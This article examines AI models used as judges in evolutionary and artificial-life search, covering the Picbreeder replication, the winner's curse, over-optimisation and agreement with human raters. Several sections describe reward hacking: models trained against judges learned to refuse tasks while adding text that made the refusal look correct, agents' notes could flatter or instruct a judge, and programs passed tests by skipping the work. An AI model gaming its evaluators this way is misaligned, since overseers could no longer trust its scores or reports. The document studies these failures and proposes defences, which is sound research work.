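Earle and colleagues used four measures. Noun match measures how closely the archive's best picture for each of 1,824 nouns fits that noun. Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures spread in an image-embedding space, and semantic coverage does the same for written captions of the pictures. Tree balance measures how evenly the pictures descend from different ancestors. Higher is better for the first three, but a high tree balance isn't necessarily good, because random branching produces the most balanced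 trees.

| Setting | Noun match | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of breeding steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| All breeding steps random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
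| No memory of earlier turns | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Full memory and a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With the default settings, which gave Gemini one previous turn as context, its archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choices. However, its pictures matched nouns better than the randomly chosen ones did, so Gemini was selecting mostly for recognisable objects.

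The instructions probably contributed to this. Earle and colleagues describe their agents as having no explicit objective, yet they prompted Gemini to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's visitors could follow whatever interested them. Gemini's instruction favored recognizable images, so an abstract pattern that a person might have loved was less likely to survive. Repeating the experiment without that instruction would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

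**Near-duplicates.** The default archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same forms, especially foxes and fishbones. Several runs with a memory of ten turns filled up with soda-can lids seen from above, some of them almost photorealistic. Earle and colleagues' interactive page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), shows a leaderboard from one of these runs where every picture is a can lid with a perfect rating of 5. A person might well give the first lid a 5, since it is remarkable to get one from a few mathematical functions. The later ones are just as recognisable but much less interesting. The ratings may also have made the repetition worse, because later sessions started from a sample that reserved places for top-rated pictures.

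Replacing a quarter of Gemini's breeding steps with random ones increased both kinds of coverage without reducing noun match. More randomness than that made the pictures less recognisable. Even when every breeding step was random and Gemini only chose where to start, the family trees stayed unbalanced because Gemini kept returning to the same few ancestors. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism". It is a serious fault in a judge that steers a search, because the search can't explore descendants of pictures the judge never picks.

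**Memory.** Without memory, Gemini often published identical pictures, and both kinds of coverage fell well below the random baseline. Including one previous turn fixed much of this, but two or ten turns gave worse results than one. The researchers suggest that a longer history overloaded the model or reinforced its earlier decisions. Coverage recovered with the full history, but those runs also included an instruction not to publish redundant or boring images, which may explain the recovery.

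Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model then in preview, scored lower on noun match than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms. The smaller Gemini 2.5 models tended towards fine-grained noise, and two open Qwen models produced almost nothing else. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Earle and colleagues consider the human archive more varied and evocative than any of Gemini's, but this is their own impression, and they recommend user studies to test it. They illustrate it with the ancestry of two cars. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Gemini's began with "Chrome Bird" and continued through "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and several kinds of chrome ornament. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a company summary with the same title as the interactive page, concludes that people are better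 at turning lucky accidents into lasting discoveries. One pair of cars is weak evidence for that, but the repeated foxes and can lids also support it.

### Uninterpretable pictures with a high score

Gemini's archive with 1,000 personalities has the highest semantic coverage in the table, 0.734, but the standard error of 0.013 makes this a tie with the human archive's 0.730. By this measure, Gemini matched thousands of human choices in the variety of things depicted, even though 10% to 20% of its 2,000 pictures were dense, mostly grey patterns in which people could recognise nothing.

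Another Gemini model wrote the personalities, which were short descriptions such as "You are searching for the visual equivalent of a wailing siren." The aim was to imitate a crowd with varied tastes. Each session used one personality at random, so with 1,000 available, a typical one was used in only two sessions. With just ten, each tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One that was searching for the red of terracotta clay published a long series of nearly identical red squares.

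Semantic coverage relies on two Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and the other model turns the captions into embeddings. A program then picks 100 captions, each as far as possible from those already picked, and draws a sphere of the same size around each one. The score is the smallest radius at which the spheres contain every caption in the archive.

A score of 0.734 means that the archive contains at least 101 captions that are all 0.734 or more apart from one another. The other 1,899 could be copies of those captions without changing the score. A few hundred meaningless patterns could therefore produce such a score if Gemini's captions for them differed enough. For example, Gemini might describe one grey texture as overlapping feathers and a very similar one as television interference. The captions would be far apart, though a person would see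 two patches of noise.

Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial attacks, inputs that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. No clear picture corresponds to a wailing siren or the smell of cinnamon, so an agent looking for either may accept a busy texture in which it can find almost anything. Many agents may then have shaped the same textures until they satisfied several personalities at once. Ordinary random pictures didn't have this effect, since the fully random archive scored only 0.692.

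Nobody told the agents to increase semantic coverage, so they weren't exploiting the measure directly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the pictures and captioned them, so if it interpreted a texture as feathers when choosing, it could easily do so again when captioning. Sakana AI's summary reports that diverse agents approached or matched the human archive in semantic diversity, but it does not mention the patterns.

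It is unclear how much of the 0.734 comes from these patterns, since the personalities may also have produced real variety. Visual coverage, which doesn't use captions, rose from 0.614 to 0.665 but stayed below the human archive's 0.681. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each picture several times and checking whether the descriptions agree. It would also help to let the captioning model answer "nothing recognisable", to use a model from another family, and to recalculate the score without the patterns. Researchers who use captions to measure the variety of Lenia runs should take the same precautions, since Lenia can easily produce such textures.

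### When a judge recognises what it sees

A judge may also rate a run highly because it recognises something from its training data. People have written about Conway's Life for more than fifty years, often with great enthusiasm, and language models have been trained on much of that writing. A judge that recognises a glider may repeat this enthusiasm without assessing the run. Prompted verdicts are much more prone to this problem than ASAL's novelty score, which is little affected because it only compares a run with its own past.

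The same doubt applies to systems that generate new things. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of OMNI-EPIC's environments, but they could not rule out that the environments resembled its training data. Earle and colleagues' agents bred a skull and a car, which people had already bred on the original Picbreeder. This might be memorization, but skulls and cars may also just be easy to form from symmetrical curves.

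Gangloff's study offers several ways to separate a model's memory from its judgement. The main judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated theorems from 0 to 9 by how significant mathematicians would consider them. Gangloff first replaced the theorems' names with a placeholder, because a name like "fermat_little" reveals that a result is well known. Removing names is not enough, since a model can recognise Pythagoras' theorem without its name.

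When Gangloff then compared the judge with the 15 features, the judge led by about five percentage points on every list of theorems, and it did slightly worse than the features on named theorems. If this lead came from memorized famous statements, it should have been largest on lists of landmark theorems and vanished on the undergraduate curriculum. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the "canon", meaning the results that mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks, and does not depend on memorizing particular statements. But undergraduate theorems probably appear in even more texts than landmark ones, so memorization could help equally with both. Learning the canon is also a kind of memorization, and it would lead a judge to rate Life above an equally good rule that nobody has written about.

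A more convincing test used papers that the judge could not have read. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted after the model's release and checked whether the judge could pick out the results that the authors had chosen to state in their introductions. The judge ranked such a result above another from the same paper 70% of the time, which memory of the papers can't explain. The figure for papers from 2010 to 2018 was 67%, but the difference means less because many of the older papers' source files were incomplete.

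Artificial-life researchers can easily copy this test, since a Lenia run with random settings has almost certainly never appeared online. They can also measure the effect of fame by showing a judge the same run with the label "Conway's Game of Life", with an invented name and with no label. A stricter test is possible if the judge reads rules instead of pictures. Life's rule is usually written B3/S23, which lists the neighbour counts at which a cell is born or survives. Swapping live and dead cells everywhere turns it into B0123478/S01234678, a rule that isn't famous but produces exactly the same worlds with the colours swapped. A judge that rates B3/S23 as far more interesting is responding to something other than behaviour.

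Another of Gangloff's results suggests that judging simulations may be harder than judging theorems. When the judge had to pick the real theorem out from slightly altered versions, with trivial ones removed, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing. The same model had written the alterations, which may have affected its choices. A search that breeds from its best runs constantly involves this kind of decision, because the candidates in each generation are small variations on the same parents.

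The other result is that the judge ranked a main definition above an ordinary one only 55% of the time, while a measure of how later work had used the definitions did so 68% of the time. A simulation rule is more like a definition than a theorem, because much of its value lies in what people can find or build with it, such as the computers in Life. Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. A search for new worlds could similarly keep a broad set of rules and test later which ones support gliders, self-copying patterns or machines.

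## When search exploits the judge's errors

A judge can be right about most runs and still be a poor guide for a search. A run can get a top score because it is good or because the judge overrates it. A search that selects runs by score alone keeps both kinds, even if no one intends to cheat.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a judge's score for a run is the run's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher uses the judge to estimate the average quality of 1,000 runs, the errors mostly cancel out and the estimate is typically off by about 0.03. But if the researcher picks the run with the highest score, that score will typically overstate the run's quality by about 2.3.

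The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because quality and error enter the score in the same way, each makes up half of the winning score on average, or about 2.3. With a perfect judge, the winning run would have had a quality of about 3.2.

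| Runs searched | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality a perfect judge would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A bigger search still finds better runs, but the judge overrates the winner by more. The overrating also grows when the judge is less accurate. If its errors are spread twice as widely as the runs' quality, the highest score among 1,000 runs is about 7.2, of which only 1.4 is quality.

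Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it through research on auctions and management. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). The winners had probably overestimated the oil. In the worked example, a researcher who knew both spreads could halve every score to estimate the winner's quality fairly, but the same run would still win.

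The judge's harmful errors are those that lift some runs above better ones near the top of the ranking. A judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best candidates determines the result, and that average accuracy can hide a failure there. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on past data, yet the option it rates highest is worth nothing.

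### When the errors have heavy tails

In the worked example, quality keeps rising because very large errors are extremely rare. But such errors are much more common when the distribution has heavy tails than when it follows a bell curve.

Suppose each run, whatever its quality, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a glitch that adds 20 points to its score. A search of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one such run, which then wins. If there is only one, its expected quality is 0, the same as for a run picked at random. The glitch lowers the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to about 1.0. The researcher would have done better to stop after 100 runs, when the winner's expected quality was about 1.6.

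Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Let V be true quality, X an independent error and t a threshold that the score must reach. If X has a heavy enough tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, then

E[ V | X + V ≥ t ] → E[ V ] as t → ∞.

The left side is the average quality of the runs that pass the threshold. At the extreme, it falls back to the average quality of all runs, so the search achieves nothing. But if the error's tail shrinks fast enough and quality has no upper limit, the left side grows without bound.

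Researchers don't know which case applies to judges of artificial life. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped on ordinary text, but one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also caution that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and a rating can't exceed 5, so errors can't be infinitely large. But if a judge mistakenly gives every soda-can lid a 5, no better picture can get a higher rating.

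The search method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of n independent candidates raises the score only slowly as n grows, and concludes that this avoids the most severe failure. That guarantee doesn't cover evolutionary search, because its candidates descend from earlier winners. A texture that the judge overrates once can have thousands of descendants.

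Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high score that the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. If the judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall if the errors are heavy-tailed, or if the changes that raise the score also make the simulation worse.

### Three routes to an inflated score

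A search can find pictures that mislead the judge just by trying variations and keeping those that score well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites a judge's instructions to make it more accurate, and reports that such a loop "does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it". In an early prototype, the optimiser's supposed improvement to the judge was to delete its instructions.

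In some worlds, the inhabitants can also influence the judge. Language-model agents write messages and notes, which a judge reading the logs sees along with the evidence. A note containing praise for its own originality, or text that reads like an instruction to the judge, could raise a rating even if nothing interesting happened. The agents don't need to know that a judge exists, because a search that copies the highest-rated agents will also spread notes that happen to flatter their writers.

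Researchers can also inflate scores by trying different models and prompts until a simulation looks open-ended, which is itself a form of search. If each prompt has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, 20 independent prompts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Real prompts overlap, which lowers the figure, but *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) still found a high rate of false positives when models labelled texts for social research. In 94.4% of cases where two groups did not truly differ, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

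The usual remedy is to choose the models and prompts before seeing any results and to report them all. An artificial-life researcher could develop the prompt on one set of runs and apply it unchanged to another.

### Fooling images and falling creatures

Researchers in digital evolution knew about this problem long before they had foundation models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, many about digital organisms that scored well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping to see them walk. Evolution instead produced tall creatures that moved fast by falling over, which they could do only once.

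Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran the classic experiment with a neural network as the judge in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "starfish" and "baseball". An evolutionary algorithm changed pictures at random and kept whichever scored highest for each category. The researchers hoped for recognisable objects but mostly got abstract patterns, many of which the network classified with over 99% confidence.

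The patterns shared features with the objects they were classified as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of the animal. A network trained to tell categories apart can rely on whatever features distinguish them, even when the rest of the object is missing. The uninterpretable pictures in the Picbreeder replication may have arisen in a similar way.

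Retraining networks to recognise the fooling images had mixed results. Evolution still found new images that fooled a handwritten-digit network after 15 rounds of retraining. One round cut the photograph network's median confidence in evolved images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder as "fooling", because it had learned the general look of pictures made by this kind of program. A Lenia judge retrained on bad Lenia runs could likewise start rejecting everything that looks like Lenia.

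### Searches against modern judges

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) comes closest to ASAL's method because its search left the image generator unchanged. The generator starts from random noise. The search tried many starting points and kept those whose images CLIP or DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv2) classified most confidently. One automatic quality measure kept improving, but another, which compares the whole collection of images with real photographs, suddenly got worse after a certain amount of search. The second measure also penalises a loss of variety, so the individual images may not have looked worse.

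Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator to score highly with automatic judges. A judge built on CLIP to predict human preferences pushed the generator towards vivid, oversaturated colours, while judges that checked for the requested objects pushed it towards plain scenes. Under every judge, the pictures showed faults such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

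The researchers then gave the judges 202 pairs of pictures, each with one faulty and one sound picture. Guessing would score 0.50. The preference judge scored 0.53, a judge of beauty 0.42, and the best existing judge 0.68. A new judge, whose prompt the researchers had tuned on about 200 labelled pictures, scored 0.80. Adding this judge to the training made the pictures more realistic on a separate benchmark, but lowered their beauty scores in most of the combinations tested.

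Even so, the generator's realism score on that benchmark rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after the original training, which used the preference judge alone. Either the training helped on balance, or the benchmark's scoring misses some of the same faults.

The robot experiments in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoid this uncertainty because the simulator recorded what the robot did. The robot's task was to open the middle drawer. Robometer, a vision-language model, used eight frames from each attempt to estimate the chance that the robot had succeeded. Training then made high-scoring behaviour more common.

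| Training signal | Change in correct drawer opened | Change in wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Judged by the success rate alone, training on Robometer's score appeared to be working. Robometer had also looked accurate before training, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to score low. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

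Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple rule. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, and all attempts together averaged 0.32. The first two averages were well above the third, so both outcomes became more common, even though successes scored highest. The rule was right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong block, and the rate of this error rose from 20% to 69%.

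Artificial-life researchers could run the same check before a search. For the prompt "cell division", they would label each of a few hundred random runs as a true division, two blobs that were there from the start, or neither. If the pairs of blobs score well above the average run, the search will probably produce more of them, even if true divisions score higher still. In a search that selects strongly for high scores, average scores matter less than which kind of run gets the highest ones.

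In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained text models to score highly with small judge models and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference standard. Before training, one small judge had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 with the reference. The text models still learned to get almost the maximum score from judges of this kind while their scores from the reference fell.

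Small judges that reasoned before scoring could still be exploited, even though the reference also gave high scores to text models trained on them. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had refused the task each time and added text that made the refusal look correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

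Search doesn't always exploit the judge's errors. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) reports that evolution with a language model as the only judge steadily produced better and more complex solutions than single attempts did. Its system first turns a vague request into a detailed specification, which probably makes the judge harder to exploit than if it were asked which result is more interesting.

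No published study appears to have measured over-optimisation in an artificial-life search. ASAL++ couldn't have detected it, since CLIP both guided the search and scored the results.

### A held-out judge

A held-out judge is one that the search never uses. In the worked example, the judge used in the search gives the winner 4.6, but a held-out judge with independent errors would give it 2.3 on average, which is its true quality. The gap between the two scores is a common measure of over-optimisation, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains.

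The measure fails to the extent that the judges share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge gives the winner a score of about 3.4, and the measure misses half of the overrating. If their errors are identical, there is no gap between their scores.

Evidence on how much judges share errors is mixed. When Nguyen and colleagues showed fooling images to a second network with the same design and training data but a different random start, it chose the same category as the first for 64% of them. Both networks were at least 99% confident in the same category for only 6%. Networks of different designs chose the same category for about 20%. So a second network would have exposed most of these images.

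Language models seem to have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found that both made many of the same mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' study, the reasoning judges had learned from the reference model's own reasoning, and OpenAI made both the reference and GPT-4.1, so neither was a very independent check.

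A held-out judge should therefore come from a different developer than the judge used in the search and, where possible, work differently. It stops being held out once researchers use it to choose among the winners, because they then select for its errors too.

### Several judges at once

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that they don't share. If each of k judges has an error variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

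ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2. The top-scoring run of 1,000 then has an expected quality of about 3.0, compared with 2.3 for one judge. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 and the expected quality is about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of such judges would raise it only to about 2.65.

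Search can also fool an average of several judges directly. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to score highly on the average of three networks with different designs. Within 4,000 generations, they had fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 categories, each with an average confidence of at least 90%. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, combining a preference judge with an object detector made training more stable but didn't remove the faults.

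Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models consistently share an error, there is no contradiction to detect.

Developers of image generators also penalise specific exploits. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines judges that score preference, requested content and unwanted additions with a penalty for exploits the developers have already observed. The penalty is sensible, but it doesn't cover exploits that nobody has noticed.

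### Judging only after the run

*TerraLingua* (2026) keeps the judge's verdicts out of the simulation, so they can't influence a run in progress. Researchers can still select for the judge's errors afterward. If they rate 100 finished runs and publish the highest-rated one, they have performed a best-of-100 search. They are also searching if they adjust the rules after each batch to get better ratings. To avoid this, they can decide in advance which runs to report, or publish the distribution of scores alongside the highest-rated run.

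### Substrates that can't draw anything they like

A search can exploit the judge's errors only through pictures that its substrate can produce. This is one argument for the Life-like rules, since there are only 262,144 of them and none can set a pixel directly. Neural cellular automata are far more flexible, and Kumar and colleagues searched them with gradient descent, which calculates how to change each setting to raise CLIP's score. Combining a flexible substrate with such a direct method is risky, although one of the resulting rules also worked from a new starting state.

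Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that restricting what a search can produce does not reliably protect the judge. They evolved some pictures by changing each pixel separately and others using the same kind of small network as in Picbreeder, which favours symmetry and repetition. The more restricted pictures, those made by the small networks, fooled the photograph network much more easily. Its median confidence was 88% for these pictures, compared with 22% for the separate-pixel pictures after four times as many generations. Regular patterns may have been easier for evolution to improve. Lenia also produces regular patterns, so its physics may make some exploits easier to find.

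### Counted checks

A program can check whether a creature still exists at step 3,000, regardless of how alive it looks to a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends never letting the judge overrule such checks, so a failed check stands even if the judge approves.

Checks work best as thresholds. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) used a rule-based judge of images that gives its maximum score once every requested object is in place. Further search can't raise the score after that, so it is less likely to lead to a degenerate solution. A check for "at least 50 live cells at step 3,000" is safer in this respect than one for "as many live cells as possible", which would reward a world that fills up completely.

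Search can exploit code too, as the falling creatures show. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that three of five program-scoring tests accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst case, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. Another test calculated costs from figures that the submitted program supplied, so rerunning the test reproduced the false result. For the same reason, a persistence check should read the simulator's state, not a counter that the search can alter. Even an accurate count can't show whether a run is interesting.

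Luo and colleagues used the simulator's state while keeping the visual judge. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the scene again and had Robometer score the new pictures, so a robot that had moved the wrong block got no credit for it. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82%. An artificial-life version for "cell division" could erase any blob that didn't descend from the first cell before CLIP scores the picture. This wouldn't require a definition of life, but it would require a reliable rule for tracking descent.

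### Looking at the winners

The most direct defence is for people to look at a sample of the highest-scoring runs. ASAL tried 160,000 runs for each prompt, so a random sample of 200 from all of them would include, on average, only one or two of the top 1,000.

Even a small audit can be useful. If people check 29 randomly chosen winners and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all the winners are mistakes. *Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a related figure, the share of answers that its automatic checker scored highly but people marked wrong, stayed below 2.3% during training. If this share rose as a search continued, that would be an early sign of over-optimisation.

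An audit of only the runs that the search kept will miss good runs that the judge scored too low, so auditors should also look at some rejected runs. They should assess the runs before seeing the scores or the prompt, which could bias them. Nguyen and colleagues note that once people knew a network had labeled a pattern a baseball, they could often see why, though they would never have called it one themselves.

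## Checking a judge against people

Auditing the winners shows how one search went, but researchers can also test a judge before relying on it by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of runs. Artificial-life researchers have seldom done this, and where they have, as in *TerraLingua*, they have not always published the level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues assume that a run that scores as novel with CLIP also looks novel to people. A few dozen viewers could test this assumption.

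One recent study of simulated soft robots gave a model and people the same choices. The other evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging videos, drawings, photographs and maths problems.

### What a check needs

Human raters should see what the judge saw, without knowing which method produced a run or how the judge scored it. In a well-designed check, *RoboHome* (2026), which generates simulated homes for training robots, asked 59 volunteers to rate the same anonymised pictures as its model judges had, in random order and on the same scale from 1 to 5.

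How often a judge agrees with people can depend heavily on the form of the evidence it sees. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked people and GPT-4o which of two AI agents had handled a web task better. GPT-4o agreed with people on 79% of the tasks when it read a text record of the agents' actions, on 68% when it also saw animations of their screens, and on 48% when it saw only the animations. There were only 25 tasks, so each gap is a few verdicts. Still, if researchers check a judge on logs, the agreement they measure may not hold when they use it on videos.

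Each run needs several raters, because when a single rater disagrees with the judge, we can't tell whether the judge is bad or the rater is unusual. It also helps to show each rater a few runs twice. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used duplicated questions to measure how often people agreed with themselves.

The sample should include dull and failed runs, because otherwise the check can't show whether the judge overrates them. It should also include the judge's top-scoring runs, because those are the ones a search will return. This sample has far more unusual runs than a random one, so researchers should report agreement separately for each type of run.

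Researchers who use people's answers to improve the judge's prompt need new simulation runs for the final test. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well models document physical work, adjusted its automatic scorer on one set of pictures and then tested the final version on 95 others, where it agreed with the majority of raters 82% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

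| | Model says alive | Model says not alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says alive | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Person says not alive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 runs, or 85%. But each of them calls 90% of the runs alive. Two raters who labeled runs at random, each choosing "alive" 90% of the time, would both choose "alive" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs and both choose "not alive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

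Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It is so low because the model correctly labelled only 5 of the 20 runs in the table that the person found lifeless. A model that labelled every run alive would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

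Agreement among human raters shows the same effect. In *RealityBench*, raters agreed 90% of the time on one task and 78% on another, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was almost equal for the two tasks, at 0.58 and 0.56. Agreement can also remain high after the correction. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, reports 92.8% agreement between a model and people, with a kappa of 0.86. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, so neither answer can have been far more common than the other.

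Kappa also depends on the proportion of runs in the sample that are alive. A judge that correctly labels 95% of living runs and 95% of lifeless ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half of the runs are alive, but only 0.63 if 95% of them are. Researchers should publish the table of counts along with the kappa so readers can see how often the judge was wrong about each type of run.

Another problem is that combining several questions into one figure can inflate agreement. In the drug-discovery study, chance-corrected agreement was higher when calculated on all the criteria pooled together than when calculated for each criterion and averaged, because pooling counted differences between the criteria as agreement. In artificial life, most viewers would agree that many Lenia runs move and that few are interesting, so pooling "Does it move?" with "Is it interesting?" would make a judge of interest look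 better than it is.

For ratings and rankings, researchers usually report a correlation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two raters put the runs. Kendall's is the share of pairs of runs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both range from −1 to 1. Neither depends on the level of the scores, so a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still put different runs above a cutoff, such as a minimum score of 4 for publication.

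Researchers also need to know how often people agree with one another. A judge that agrees with people 66% of the time is poor if two people agree 95% of the time, but about as good as another person if they agree 65% of the time. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, made this comparison for a model that labelled pictures. In four of the five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

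Even so, replacing people with the model would have changed some of that study's results. A person judged that an intervention had removed a reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, but the model labeled only 16 that way. One effect fell from 7.9 percentage points with the human labels to 2.5 with the model's and was no longer statistically significant. Researchers who want to use a judge to compare two simulation methods should check whether human labels would lead to the same conclusion.

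### Soft robots chosen by a model and by students

The closest test in artificial life comes from Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*. They evolved simulated animals (animats) by having a model choose which of two moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". They also used "dynamically" and "motionlessly", which describe movement more directly.

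Each animat is a soft robot made of square blocks on a 7 × 7 grid. Some blocks are rigid, some are soft, and some are actuators that stretch and shrink horizontally or vertically in a 60-step cycle. The animat's genes set the type of each block and where in the cycle each actuator starts.

The judge was a compressed version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. It compared two animats at a time, each shown as a row of four snapshots, one row above the other. The researchers coloured every block red so that colour wouldn't reveal its type. The prompt told Gemma to describe the shapes and how they changed, then define the term, before choosing. Gemma then judged each pair again with the rows swapped, and only consistent choices counted.

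Each population had 30 animats and evolved for 50 generations. To select each parent, the program drew two animats at random and had Gemma pick the winner. The researchers ran this five times for each term and compared the results with random selection. By the end, two animats in the same population differed in an average of 33.9 genes under random selection, but in fewer than 20 for every term when Gemma chose. Gemma's choices were therefore consistent enough to steer evolution.

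Gemma also chose animats from the last generation more often than those from the first. But for "adorably" and "solemnly", its answers before and after the swap conflicted almost as often as they favored the later animat. Gemma had also guided the search, so this comparison can't show whether a person would find the later animats more adorable.

#### The human comparison

Nine university students then replaced Gemma as the judge for three of the terms. Each student guided one population for 20 generations, making 30 choices per generation. The students began with the same populations and opening pairs that Gemma had judged, so the researchers could count how often the student and Gemma chose the same animat. The last column shows the 95% range that 90 independent choices would give.

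| Term | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adorably | 43.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 33% to 54% |
| Weirdly | 76.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 52% to 72% |
| Solemnly | 50.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 45% to 66% |

Random choices would agree half the time. Only agreement on "weirdly" was noticeably higher, and its p-value of about 0.03 is weak evidence when three terms are tested. Agreement over all 270 choices was 53.7%, which is also compatible with chance.

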